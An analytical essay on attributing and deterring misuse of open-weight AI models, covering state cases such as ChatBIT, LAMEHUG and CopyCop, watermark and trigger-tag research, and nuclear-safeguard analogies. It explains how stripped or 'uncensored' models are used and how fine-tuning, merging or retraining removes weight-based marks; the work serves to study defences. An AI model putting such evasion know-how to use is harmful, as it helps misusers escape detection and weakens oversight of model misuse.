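No outside authority can search the computers of a foreign army or intelligence service the way police with a warrant can search a home user's laptop. The public learns about states' use of open-weight models mostly from the states' own publications, and from attacks and propaganda that reach other countries. The best-known case became public because the people who altered the model wrote a paper about it.

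### ChatBIT

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, presented ChatBIT, a model for answering questions on military subjects. Two of the six researchers worked at the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the others at two civilian universities. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online. ChatBIT scored between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher than Vicuna-13B, another model derived from Llama, on four measures of how closely an answer matches a reference text.

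A paper on a military AI model built on Meta's Llama appeared in a Chinese defence journal in mid-2024. It drew wide attention only on 1 November, when *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) described it for Reuters. The reporters did not need a fingerprint to identify the base model, because the paper named it. Meta told them that any use of its models by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", which ruled out military, warfare and espionage uses. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) called such restrictions "paper tigers". Meta had few ways to enforce its policy on a model that anyone could download.

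No lawsuit or penalty against the researchers seems to have followed. China's defence ministry and the institutions involved did not reply to Reuters. Most of the pressure was on American policy. Fortune (2024) reported that Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, cited the case in support of export controls. Meta responded that one outdated version of an American model was "irrelevant" when China was investing more than $1 trillion in technology and Chinese companies were releasing open models just as fast.

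On 4 November, three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies could use Llama, along with contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Meta had probably planned this before the report, but the announcement changed what evidence of military use could prove. Until then, a copy of Llama trained on military text was a likely breach of Meta's terms, whoever had trained it. Afterwards, whether the same copy was a breach might depend on whether it belonged to Lockheed Martin or the PLA, which a lineage test can't show.

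The academy does not seem to have become more cautious. On 13 December it filed a patent application for a system that writes Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, reports that the application refers to using Llama, among other foreign and Chinese models. The first listed inventor is Geng Guotong, a ChatBIT researcher whom Reuters had named six weeks earlier. The work may be older than the Reuters report, but the inventors could easily have left Llama out of the application.

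The paper's abstract gives ChatBIT's base model as LLaMA-13B, the name of Meta's first version, but Reuters identified it as Llama 2, which Meta released under a different licence. Anyone with ChatBIT's weights could probably use a lineage test to find out which is right, but there is no sign that anyone outside China has them, and the answer would make no practical difference to the researchers.

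Much of the evidence about China's military use of AI is similarly public. Haver relied on PLA newspapers, academic papers, patents and procurement records. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Contractors and researchers may exaggerate in these documents, as Haver warns, because they want their tools to sound effective. Outsiders also depend on the PLA's willingness to publish them. If foreign governments began to punish institutes for what they admit in their papers, the institutes could stop naming their base models, and outsiders would know less.

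### Open-weight models in state-linked operations

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, learned that government bodies were receiving emails with malware attached, supposedly from a ministry official. The malware, which CERT-UA's *UAC-0001 cyberattacks on the security and defense sector* (2025) names LAMEHUG, stole documents and used a language model to write some of its own commands. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), from SSSCIP, the Ukrainian agency that oversees CERT-UA, attributes the attack "with moderate confidence" to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian special services. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) names the same group without that reservation and describes the attack as Google's first sighting of malware that queried a language model in live operations.

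The model was a coding version of Alibaba's Qwen. LAMEHUG sent its requests to a copy hosted by Hugging Face, so the attackers did not run the model themselves. Google thinks they probably used stolen credentials to access it. Investigators could easily identify the model because the emails led them to the program, which contained the model's name. Hugging Face may also have had records of the requests.

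If the attackers had run Qwen on their own server, the emails would still have arrived and investigators would still have found the program. But the program might have shown only a server's address, and no hosting company would have had any records. Investigators could probably still have named APT28, since neither Ukrainian notice gives the choice of model as a reason for suspecting the group, but they would have known less about which model the group used.

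A test for tampering would probably have found nothing. Neither CERT-UA nor Google reports that the attackers altered Qwen, and the attackers may not have needed to, since their program prompted it for fairly ordinary computer commands.

CopyCop, a network of fake news websites, is a better example of a state-aligned group using stripped models. Recorded Future assessed in 2024 that it was "likely aligned with the Russian government". The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia spreads AI-generated disinformation by imitating Western news outlets* explains that the evidence included Russian hosting, shared security certificates, and promotion of the sites' articles by known Russian propaganda outlets. None of this evidence depended on identifying a model.

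After press reports about the CopyCop network, its operators moved their American hosting and left fewer traces of AI in their articles, according to Recorded Future (2024). A year later, Recorded Future (2025) identified two "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 that CopyCop was probably running on its own computers. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* presents this as a move away from Western AI providers. Exposure did not stop the network, which had also grown by more than 200 websites. It may have encouraged the move to private use, though the operators may also have wanted a model that would not refuse to write propaganda.

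The operators of CopyCop, a Russian fake-news network, revealed which model they used. Cybersecurity News' *Russian Fake-News Network CopyCop Added 200+ New Websites* reports that the evidence came from traces in published articles and from a script that John Mark Dougan showed in an interview with French television. Dougan is an American fugitive in Russia, and Recorded Future suspects him of helping to run the network.

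In August 2026 the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 reported that Chinese state-linked groups had more than doubled their attacks since adopting DeepSeek and other open models (CybersecAsia, *Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled cyberattacks using inexpensive open-source AI*, 2026). The groups may have had other reasons to attack more often. According to OODA Loop, TeamT5 could link the attacks to the groups but could not always tell which model a group had used.

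| Case | Country that made the model | Country of the users | What revealed the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT | United States | China | The researchers' own paper |
| LAMEHUG | China | Russia, with moderate confidence | The name in the recovered program |
| CopyCop | United States | Russia, probably | Traces in articles and a television interview |
| Groups that TeamT5 studied | Mostly China | China | Sometimes nothing |

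No planted fingerprint or watermark identified the model in any of these cases.

Groups that want to stay hidden don't always choose a private model. Google reports that state-sponsored groups from North Korea, Iran and China kept using Gemini, its closed model, although Google can read their requests. One Iranian group asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address and encryption key of the group's own control server, which helped Google disrupt the group's work. The groups faced a high chance of being observed, but the usual penalty was the loss of an account, which a state can replace.

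### Who attacked, and with which model?

A government that is considering retaliation needs to know who attacked it. Knowing the model helps only if some suspects are more likely than others to have used it. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

odds after = odds before × P(this model | suspect) / P(this model | someone else)

Finding out that an attacker used a popular open-weight model usually reveals little about who the attacker was, because everyone can download the model. Suppose, using invented figures, that investigators are 60 per cent sure a particular group carried out an attack, and then discover that the attacker used Qwen. If this group uses Qwen in 10 per cent of its operations and the other suspects use it in 8 per cent of theirs, the discovery multiplies the odds that the group was responsible by 1.25, which makes the investigators 65 per cent sure. That increase would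 rarely change a decision about sanctions, let alone a military response.

Model attribution would be far more useful if the group had a private version. Suppose investigators matched the attack to a fine-tuned copy of Qwen that they had previously found on the group's server, and the group was 20 times as likely as anyone else to have that copy. The odds that the group was responsible would rise to 30 to 1, a probability of about 97 per cent. The group's own fine-tuning would have made the copy identifiable. But to make the comparison, investigators would need the earlier copy and either the new weights or enough of the model's output, and the group could avoid a match by starting again from a fresh download.

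A model's country of origin is a poor guide to the attacker's country. A test on LAMEHUG's model would have pointed to a Chinese company, while the other evidence pointed to Russia. An attacker could deliberately choose a rival country's model to mislead investigators, although nothing suggests that APT28 did so.

Evidence from model attribution is easier to share than much of what intelligence agencies gather. A government that has spied on an attacker's network may not want to reveal how it got its information, but it could publish a fingerprint test for other governments to repeat. This could help persuade allies, though they would still need other evidence that the accused state had used the model.

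### Deterrence when blame is uncertain

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Sandeep Baliga, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Alexander Wolitzky, 2020) models several states that may each attack one defender. The defender receives a signal that may miss an attack, raise a false alarm or point to the wrong state. The defender wants to retaliate only against the guilty state, so it acts only when it is confident enough. A state attacks if its gain is worth the additional risk of retaliation.

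An aggressive state therefore draws suspicion away from the others. If China attacks more often, the defender will suspect China in more of the doubtful cases. Russia then has less to fear, so it attacks more often too. The model still has only one equilibrium, or stable pattern of behaviour for all the states.

Some improvements in attribution strengthen deterrence. The defender gains from having fewer false alarms, from detecting more attacks without making attackers harder to identify, and from getting no signal instead of one that points to the wrong state. But detecting more attacks can weaken deterrence if the additional attacks are hard to trace, and so can seeking too much certainty about who was responsible.

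The danger of too much certainty is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a defender retaliates whenever it is at least 80 per cent sure, and that after every attack it is 85 per cent sure which state was responsible. It always retaliates. Now it adds a test. In 60 per cent of cases the result raises its confidence to 95 per cent, and in the other 40 per cent it lowers it to 70 per cent. The average is still 85 per cent, but the defender now retaliates in only 60 per cent of cases. A guilty state's risk of retaliation falls from 100 per cent to

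0.6 × 0.95 / 0.85 ≈ 67%

With the test, innocent suspects would face retaliation 20 per cent of the time instead of always, so a defender might reasonably want it even though it gives a state considering an attack less to fear.

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky also find that a defender can deter more attacks by committing in advance to a policy of retaliation. That policy should not necessarily be harsher after every signal than it would be without the commitment, because a state that expects punishment whether or not it attacks has little reason to hold back.

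Jon Lindsay (2015), in *Tipping the scales*, is more optimistic about deterring serious attacks. He argues that attribution is difficult partly because victims of minor attacks don't think an investigation is worth the expense. A government that has suffered a major attack will spend much more on finding the culprit and be more willing to retaliate. Ambitious operations also give the attacker more chances to make a mistake. This would explain why anonymous low-value attacks are common and high-value ones are rare.

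Neither work is about marks in AI models, so this paragraph is an inference from them. By Lindsay's argument, tamper evidence would be least useful for the least and most serious attacks. Few governments would retaliate over a batch of fake news articles even if they knew which model had written them. After an attack on a power grid, investigators would have other evidence, such as intercepted messages, captured software and perhaps informants, so identifying the model would add little. Tamper evidence might matter for attacks between these extremes, when the other evidence leaves a government just short of the confidence it needs to retaliate.

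Work by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky suggests that a fingerprint could sometimes do harm. If Russia used Qwen and a defender treated the match as evidence against China, the defender would blame the wrong state in a case that otherwise had no clear culprit, and Russia would have less to fear. An inconclusive test could also make a defender too unsure to act when it would have acted without the test. A defender can avoid the first problem by treating the model as weak evidence of who used it. The second is harder to avoid, because it is difficult to justify ignoring a test after paying for it.

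### What a state stands to lose

A developer can sue a company that breaches its model's licence, but it usually can't sue a state, at least in the developer's own country. American law generally protects foreign states from lawsuits. It makes an exception for commercial activity, but an army's intelligence work would be unlikely to qualify. Meta would also struggle to collect any damages from the PLA. New economic sanctions may add little to the restrictions already in place. Cheung found that researchers at two Chinese defence conglomerates, AVIC and NORINCO, had also worked with Llama 2. The United States had already sanctioned NORINCO and designated AVIC as a company with ties to the PLA.

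A state that secretly uses an open-weight model can deny carrying out the attack, using the model, or both. A fingerprint makes it harder to deny using the model, but the state can truthfully reply that anyone can download it. That reply is weaker if investigators find the state's own private version of the model.

States with a strong AI industry can also train their own models or have a domestic company do it. Haver judges that the PLA very likely adopted DeepSeek's models rapidly in early 2025. DeepSeek was a capable Chinese alternative, which is enough to explain the switch without any fear of legal action from Meta. The PLA probably gains little from using a marked American model instead of a Chinese one, so a modest risk of exposure would probably lead it to switch models and continue its military projects. Countries that cannot train a leading model have less choice, but they can still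 download one from a foreign company, as the Russian cases show.

Reputation is the strongest reason to think that evidence might influence a state. Some governments want to be seen as responsible users of AI, and a published test showing they had broken a promise could embarrass them. In September 2024 Lieutenant General He Lei, a former deputy head of the Academy of Military Science, called for the United Nations to restrict the use of AI in warfare. Two months later, Cheung contrasted this with the academy's work on ChatBIT. But Beijing did not reply to Reuters, and the December patent application suggests that the academy felt little pressure.

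Reputation may matter more to governments that depend on the developer or its country. An allied defence ministry with permission to use Llama could lose it, and a country that buys American chips could find them harder to get. Like Cursor, these governments are easy to identify and have something to lose, but they are probably also the least likely to use a stripped model for an attack. Seals on nuclear material influence states more because governments have agreed to let inspectors check them, and no comparable agreement covers open-weight models.

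## Can the outputs of a stripped model reveal it?

Some misuse works only if the model's output reaches other people. A phishing email has to land in the victim's inbox, a fake news photograph has to circulate, and malware has to run on someone else's computer. Phishing is a common case. Aremu, Baser and colleagues note in *The Fragility of Trigger-Tag Mechanisms for Misuse Detection in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) that 80 of the publicly accessible malicious services that Lin and colleagues studied could write phishing emails.

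Other misuse produces nothing that an outsider could examine. When someone asks a stripped model for advice on planning an attack, only that person sees the answer, so even a mark hidden in every sentence would reach nobody else. If they later act on the advice, the police may find a device or a victim, but not the text that helped. Marks in outputs are therefore relevant mainly to fraud, propaganda, fake images and malware.

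### Marks added while the model writes

A language model writes one token at a time by scoring every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs the model uses the scores to pick the next one. A common kind of watermark changes the scores before the software picks. At each step, the software uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to choose a "green list", which might cover a quarter of the vocabulary, and raises the scores of the tokens on it. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count how many tokens in a text came from their green lists.

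Suppose a passage has 200 tokens and each green list covers a quarter of the vocabulary. An unmarked passage should contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6. If the detector counts 80, the passage is almost certainly marked, because only about two unmarked passages in a million would score that high (treating each token as an independent draw). A 50-token message with the same proportion of green tokens (20 of 50) is much weaker evidence, because about 1.4 per cent of unmarked messages of that length would have at least that many.

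Marks of this kind suit companies that run their models on their own servers. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google already uses such a system on a large scale. The user of an open-weight model can skip the marking step, because the mark was never in the weights.

### Marks built into the weights

A developer who wants every copy of the model to produce marked text has to change the weights. One way, called distillation, is to train a copy of the model to imitate the output of a version that uses green lists. The copy learns to favour green tokens without the watermarking software, and the original detector still works on its text.

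Another way is to edit the weights directly. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, change only the model's last layer, a matrix U that turns the model's internal state h into a score for each token. They add a second matrix, ΔW:

scores = (U + ΔW) · h

ΔW selects among a fixed set of green lists according to the meaning of the text so far, so a paraphrase tends to use the same lists as the original. To check a text of T tokens, the developer compares its probability under the marked and unmarked models, as Shekhar and colleagues' detector does:

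score of the text = (1/T) × Σ log(p_marked / p_original)

Text from the marked model tends to score higher than unmarked text. Bakshi and colleagues set the threshold so that 1 per cent of unmarked passages would be falsely flagged, then tested 200-token passages that continued news articles. The detector caught at least 99.9 per cent of those written by a marked version of Llama 2. After another model paraphrased the passages, the detector still caught 91 per cent of the Llama 2 texts and 79 per cent of those from Mistral's model. The method works only if nobody else has the unmarked original, so a developer can't apply it to a model whose weights are already public.

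Any text watermark also depends on the model having several good words to choose from. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, suspect that fine-tuning on mathematics narrowed their model's choices and so made its mathematical answers harder to watermark. Malware may be hard to watermark for the same reason, since code has to follow strict rules. If the attacker compiles the program before sending it, the victim never receives the text that the model wrote.

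### Trigger-tags

Ordinary watermarks appear in both customer service replies and phishing emails. They also appear whether or not anyone has removed the model's safeguards, so they can't show that a model is stripped. A trigger-tag is a mark meant to appear in outputs only when someone uses a model for a chosen kind of misuse.

In *Paladin*, Pang, Meng and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 to add a tag to their answer when a request contains a trigger related to phishing. Before release, the developer trains the model on phishing requests paired with tagged answers, mixed with ordinary emails that have no tag. In the simplest version, the trigger is the phrase "phishing email" in the user's request, and the tag is an invisible character after "Dear" or "Subject", which a text search can find. A subtler trigger covers requests that describe a phishing email without calling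 it one, and a subtler tag is a slight shift in word choice. To detect that shift, the examiner has to compare the text's probability under the tagged and untagged models.

The table shows how many phishing emails the detector caught when nobody had altered the tagged Llama 2 model or its outputs. Each range covers four versions that differ in how much of the model the training could change.

| The request | The tag | Phishing emails detected |
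|---|---|---|
| Contains "phishing email" | Invisible character | Over 99% |
| Describes one without the phrase | Invisible character | 48–52% |
| Contains "phishing email" | Shift in word choice | 71–77% |
| Describes one without the phrase | Shift in word choice | 75–85% |

Pang and colleagues claim in their abstract that detection exceeds 90 per cent in all four settings, but these figures support the claim for only one. That setting is also the least realistic, because a fraudster doesn't need to use the word "phishing". In another test, they trained models on the phrase alone and then left it out of the requests. With the simplest of their three training methods, the detector caught at most 14 per cent of the emails from any of the three models. With a method that rewards preferred answers over rejected ones, it caught between 35 and 99 per cent, depending on the model and the version.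 But on Llama 3, that method also made the detector classify more than 80 per cent of ordinary emails as phishing.

The invisible character does have an advantage in speed. Searching the test emails for it took less than a second, while a language model took five to seven minutes to judge the same emails. Detecting the shift in word choice took about three to six minutes, so it was not much faster than the language model.

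Trigger-tags also face a conflict between detection and deterrence, because a developer has to publicise a mark for it to deter anyone. Pang and colleagues designed theirs to be hard to notice, and concede that people who learn of such a defence can easily remove it through further training. Their method suits detection, which is their stated goal, better than deterrence.

Their own test of deliberate retraining was mild because it assumed an attacker with only 250 phishing emails to train on. Most of the tags kept working. In October 2026 Aremu and colleagues reported that existing trigger-tags stop working once an attacker controls the model or edits its outputs.

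### How well do the marks last?

People often compress, fine-tune or merge open-weight models for innocent reasons. Merging averages the weights of two versions to combine their strengths. If these changes remove a mark, the developer loses track of much ordinary use as well as misuse.

Gloaguen and colleagues marked a seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in five ways, modified it, and checked whether a detector could still recognise its text. They allowed a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, so flagging texts at random at that rate would catch 5 per cent of the marked ones. For the distilled green-list mark, detection began at 99 per cent and hardly changed when they compressed the model. Merging the model equally with the unmarked original lowered detection to 50 per cent. Fine-tuning all the weights on general web text lowered it to 35 per cent after 500 training steps and 22 per cent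 after 2,500. None of the other four marks did better than 29 per cent after 2,500 steps.

Scharff and colleagues have since simulated merging while training the mark into the model, which raised detection after merging by 25 percentage points on average. But fine-tuning still reduced detection from about 98 per cent to between 15 and 40 per cent, at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The loss was greatest on the subject of the fine-tuning. *MarkTune* (2025) reports that, at the same false-alarm rate, detection of another mark fell from 96 per cent to 75 per cent after compression and to 58 per cent after merging. Compression reduced detection more here than in the earlier tests, perhaps partly because the threshold was stricter.

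The mark that Bakshi and colleagues designed lasted better in some of their tests. They fine-tuned the marked Llama 2 to follow instructions, a common step in making a chatbot. Detection stayed at 100 per cent on news-style text but was only 70 per cent on answers to instructions. The lower figure is more relevant to misuse, because someone who wants a phishing email will usually ask for one. They also tested whether training models on up to 60 million tokens of web text would remove the marks. Every mark they compared became weaker, although theirs kept the most strength.

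Gloaguen and colleagues did not test abliteration. It is meant to alter little besides the refusals, so a mark in the weights might well survive it. But someone who strips a model by fine-tuning may erase the mark without knowing it was there. The experiments also used models that are small by 2026 standards, so the figures may not hold for the largest open-weight models.

### One file, many users

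If a mark survives, the police can tell which model probably wrote the text, but not who used it, because everyone downloads the same file and every copy produces the same mark. For a popular model, that would leave an enormous number of possible users. Marks that differ by recipient could narrow the search, but only if the developer knows who the recipients are.

The mark also doesn't show that the sender ran the model privately, since they could have used a copy on a hosting company's servers or pasted in text that someone else had generated. It isn't evidence against the developer either. With closed models, researchers worry that an attacker will forge a company's watermark on offensive text to embarrass it. Gloaguen and colleagues consider forgery a minor problem for open-weight models, since anyone can make the model write harmful text with a genuine mark.

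A missing watermark is weak evidence that a model has been stripped. A buyer knows something is wrong with an unsealed jar of jam because every jar should have a seal, but most emails shouldn't have a watermark, since people wrote them or used unmarked models. Even if a developer designed a watermark that vanishes when someone strips the model, the recipient of an unmarked email would have no reason to suspect that it came from a stripped model.

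### Scanning a million messages

The examples so far have started from a suspicious text. An email company looking for marked messages would have to test everyone's mail, and false alarms would become the main problem.

Suppose the company scans a million messages, of which 100 carry the mark. Its detector catches 90 per cent of marked messages and wrongly flags 1 per cent of unmarked ones. It flags 90 of the 100 marked messages, but also 1 per cent of the other 999,900, which is 9,999. Of the 10,089 flags, only 90 are right, or about 0.9 per cent. In general, if π is the share of messages that carry the mark, s the share of marked messages that the detector catches and f the false-positive rate, then

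share of flags that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Catching every marked message would barely help, since 100 correct flags out of 10,099 is still less than 1 per cent. Reducing false positives makes a much bigger difference:

| False-positive rate | Marked messages flagged | Unmarked messages flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |
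| 0.01% | 90 | About 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | About 10 | 90% |

For half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag only about one unmarked message in 11,000. Most of the studies above report detection at false-positive rates of 1 or 5 per cent. Establishing that a rate is very low also takes a large test. A detector that made no false flags on 500 texts, like the one that Shekhar and colleagues studied, could still wrongly flag about 0.6 per cent of unmarked messages, or 6,000 in a million.

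With green lists, the company can calculate the false-positive rate instead of estimating it from samples, and a long passage can pass a very strict test, as the earlier example of 80 green tokens out of 200 showed. Many phishing messages are shorter than 200 tokens. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that their detector has no calculated false-positive rate, because the typical score of unmarked text depends on its source. A threshold that works for news articles might produce many more false alarms on office emails.

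Each developer would also need its own detector. If 20 developers marked their models and each detector had an independent false-positive rate of 1 per cent, at least one would wrongly flag about 18 per cent of unmarked messages (1 − 0.99²⁰).

Combining several messages from the same sender is more promising. If the detector's errors are independent, it would wrongly flag three unmarked messages in a row one time in a million, and correctly flag all three of a sender's marked messages 73 per cent of the time. The errors won't be fully independent, because one person's messages resemble each other. Fraudsters also switch accounts, which would leave the company with fewer messages to combine.

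### Who would run the detectors?

Email companies and social networks see the messages, but developers hold the keys and the original weights. Even if a law required developers to mark their models' outputs, the two groups would have to cooperate to check the marks. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that the developer keep the original weights private and offer detection as an online service. An email company would then have to send its customers' mail to the developer, who might be in another country, and the developer would have to run its models over every message. This would take a lot of computing and seriously intrude on customers' privacy, but produce few correct flags.

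An email company could itself search for Paladin's invisible character with very little effort. But it would need to know which character to look for, and the tag would become harder to keep secret as more companies learned of it.

An email company could reasonably treat a flag as one sign among many, alongside the sender's address, the links in the message and complaints from other recipients. Deleting the message or closing the account because of the flag alone would mostly punish innocent people. Even a correct flag doesn't prove misuse, since a shop may use the same model to write its newsletter, and a security firm may send fake phishing emails to train its clients' staff.

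The police would be more likely to start from a victim's complaint than from a flag. A watermark might help them connect several frauds to the same model, which is weak evidence that the same person committed them. The watermark could be more useful if they seized a suspect's computer and found that model on it.

The developer couldn't withdraw the copies, but it could use the total number of flags to estimate how common marked messages are, without accusing anyone. If q is the share of all messages flagged, the share that carry the mark is

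π = (q − f) / (s − f)

If the company flags 5.45 per cent of messages with the same detector, about 5 per cent carry the mark. This estimate could help a developer decide how to release its next model, but it would be far less useful for rare misuse. If 100 messages in a million were marked, the company would flag 1.009 per cent of messages, compared with 1 per cent if none were, and a tiny error in its estimate of the false-positive rate would hide the difference.

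## Could law or inspection make private tampering visible?

Detectors can examine only what a user sends to other people. Learning what happens on a private computer would require either a right to inspect it or records kept by another party, such as a cloud company. Nuclear safeguards are the best-developed system that combines tamper evidence with a right of inspection, and deterrence is one of their stated aims.

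### Seals on nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments don't divert civilian uranium and plutonium to weapons. Its inspectors count and measure the material, then seal containers that nobody needs to open, so they may not have to measure the contents again at the next visit. The best-known seal is a single-use metal cap. The IAEA gives each cap a number and unique markings on its inner surface, and records them before an inspector receives it. When an inspector later replaces the cap, the agency can compare the old one with its record. Someone who cut off the cap and fitted a copy would have to reproduce markings that are hidden while the cap is closed. Inspectors also examine the container, because someone could cut through its side without breaking the seal.

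A seal shows whether someone has opened the container, but not who. The IAEA can manage without knowing who because the government has accepted responsibility for the material. In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 surveillance cameras and spent 14,302 days in the field.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires members without nuclear weapons to accept checks on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Under the model agreement, the aim of these checks is "timely detection" of any diversion of a significant quantity of material, and deterrence "by the risk of early detection". An IAEA booklet (1983) gives the significant quantity of plutonium as 8 kilograms, roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors aim for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss of that size, with less than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The actual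 rate of false alarms is far lower because inspectors follow up every anomaly.

They can reach that target without opening every container. Suppose a store holds 200 identical containers, and a state would have to empty ten of them to get enough for a bomb. If inspectors open 51 at random, the chance that they miss all ten is

(149/200) × (148/199) × … × (140/191) ≈ 0.049

so they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This calculation works only because they know that there are 200 containers.

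The 90 to 95 per cent target applies to counting and measuring, not to seals. In 1983 the IAEA had no satisfactory way to calculate how much seals and cameras add to the chance of detection. The agency now calls its seals very efficient at deterring unauthorised access. That may well be true, but the effect would be hard to quantify.

The IAEA also recognised that detection alone might not worry a state that expected no effective sanctions. Its board must report violations to the UN Security Council and can suspend assistance, but the agency cannot force a state to comply. The IAEA expected other governments' reactions to matter most, and noted that states are very reluctant to say in advance how they would punish a breach.

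The IAEA wanted the risk of detection to be high enough that a state determined to have a bomb would not secretly divert nuclear material but would choose another route, such as leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. That would still be bad news, but other governments would have warning. A person who switches from a marked AI model to an unmarked one gives no such warning.

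### Late detection and secret sites

Inspection can detect a violation too late to prevent its consequences. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, compared the IAEA's detection goals with the time a state would need to make a weapon. The agency estimated that a prepared state could turn plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days. Cochran thought this estimate reasonable because he estimated that Los Alamos made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Yet the agency's goal was to detect the loss of such material within a month.

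Some plants also process too much material to measure exactly. Cochran describes a plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The fuel contains about 800 kilograms of plutonium, and the measurements are uncertain by 0.5 to 1 per cent, or 4 to 8 kilograms. A state could therefore remove up to a bomb's worth each year without exceeding the normal error. In a plant ten times the size, it could remove that much in about a month.

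The most serious weakness is that seals protect only declared material. In 1983 inspectors had no right to search for unreported sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. Cochran cites Marvin Miller's estimate that a centrifuge plant able to make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year could occupy about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts of power.

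If a is the chance of detecting diversion from a declared site and u is the chance of finding a secret one, a state that can choose between the two faces a risk of only

min(a, u)

With invented figures of 0.95 and 0.2, the risk is 0.2. Better seals might raise *a* to 0.99, but the state would still face a risk of 0.2.

Since 1997 states have been able to sign an additional protocol that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(2) IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024) counts 135 non-nuclear-weapon states that had ratified one by May 2023. Under a protocol, inspectors can enter a location within 24 hours, and sometimes with two hours' notice. They did so 183 times in 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

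Even so, in 2024 the IAEA could conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. For 61 others, its conclusion covered only declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. The IAEA's *Nuclear Verification* shows that states without a protocol also receive only the narrower conclusion.

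### What open-weight models lack

Private copies of open-weight models resemble the undeclared sites. The features that make nuclear seals useful are all missing:

| | Nuclear material | Private copies of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Declared items | Governments must report their material and plants | Nobody has a list of copies |
| Right of entry | Inspectors enter under an agreement | Police generally need grounds for a search |
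| Countable objects | Material has a weight, and a theft leaves a gap | A copied file leaves the original in place |
| Body that receives findings | The IAEA's board, which reports violations to the Security Council | None |

The third row would be the hardest to change by agreement. Governments chose nuclear material for inspection partly because it was unusually easy to control. According to the IAEA's booklet, instruments could detect it easily and measure it accurately, and in the early years it was scarce, expensive and confined to a few countries. The booklet contrasts it with poison gases and bacteria. Models are more like bacteria because both can be multiplied cheaply.

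If a million people kept a stripped model at home and an inspector could visit five homes a day, the IAEA's 14,302 days in the field would be enough to visit about 71,500 homes, or 7 per cent. Each visit would be far more intrusive than counting fuel rods at a power station, and the user could delete the file when the inspector arrived.

Governments also accept nuclear inspection in return for access to trade. The IAEA wrote in 1983 that there would be little or no international trade in nuclear plant and materials without safeguards. A person who has already downloaded a model needs nothing more from its developer, so the developer has nothing to offer in return for an inspection.

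### California's disclosure marks

California has come closer than most governments to requiring a seal on AI outputs. The state passed the AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in 2024. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed the Act's start until 2 August 2026 and added duties for websites that host models. SB 1000, which took effect on 30 September 2026, rewrote much of the Act.

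The Act requires developers of generative AI systems to place a "latent disclosure", a mark that people don't normally notice, in images, video and audio. The mark must give the developer's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. Developers must also offer a free tool that checks for the marks. The duties don't cover text, as LexBlog points out, so they would not affect a phishing email or written instructions for making a weapon.

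Under the *California AI Transparency Act* as first passed, a developer that licensed its system had to require the licensee to keep the marking function working. If the developer discovered that the licensee had disabled it, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, a court could order a licensee who kept using the system to stop.

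Revocation did not suit open-weight models because Apache 2.0, one of the most common licences for them, grants its permissions irrevocably. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the procedure that replaced it. A developer who knows that an "identifiable licensee" has disabled the marks now has 72 hours to withdraw permission or notify the licensee. A licensee who receives a notice has 96 hours to restore the marks or stop using the system, including any copies, and must report back. Together, the two deadlines allow up to a week. If the licensee doesn't comply, the developer must tell the state's attorney general.

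But the deadline runs only from when the developer learns of the tampering, and SB 1000 states that developers need not monitor or investigate what licensees do. Someone who downloads an image model and disables its marks at home may technically be a licensee, but the developer would rarely know the person's name or what they had done. The rule is easier to enforce against a company that licenses the model under a contract.

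The law also concerns marks rather than safeguards. Someone could remove every refusal from an image model and still comply with the Act by leaving the marks working. The marks might then help to trace images that the person shared, unless the person removed the marks first.

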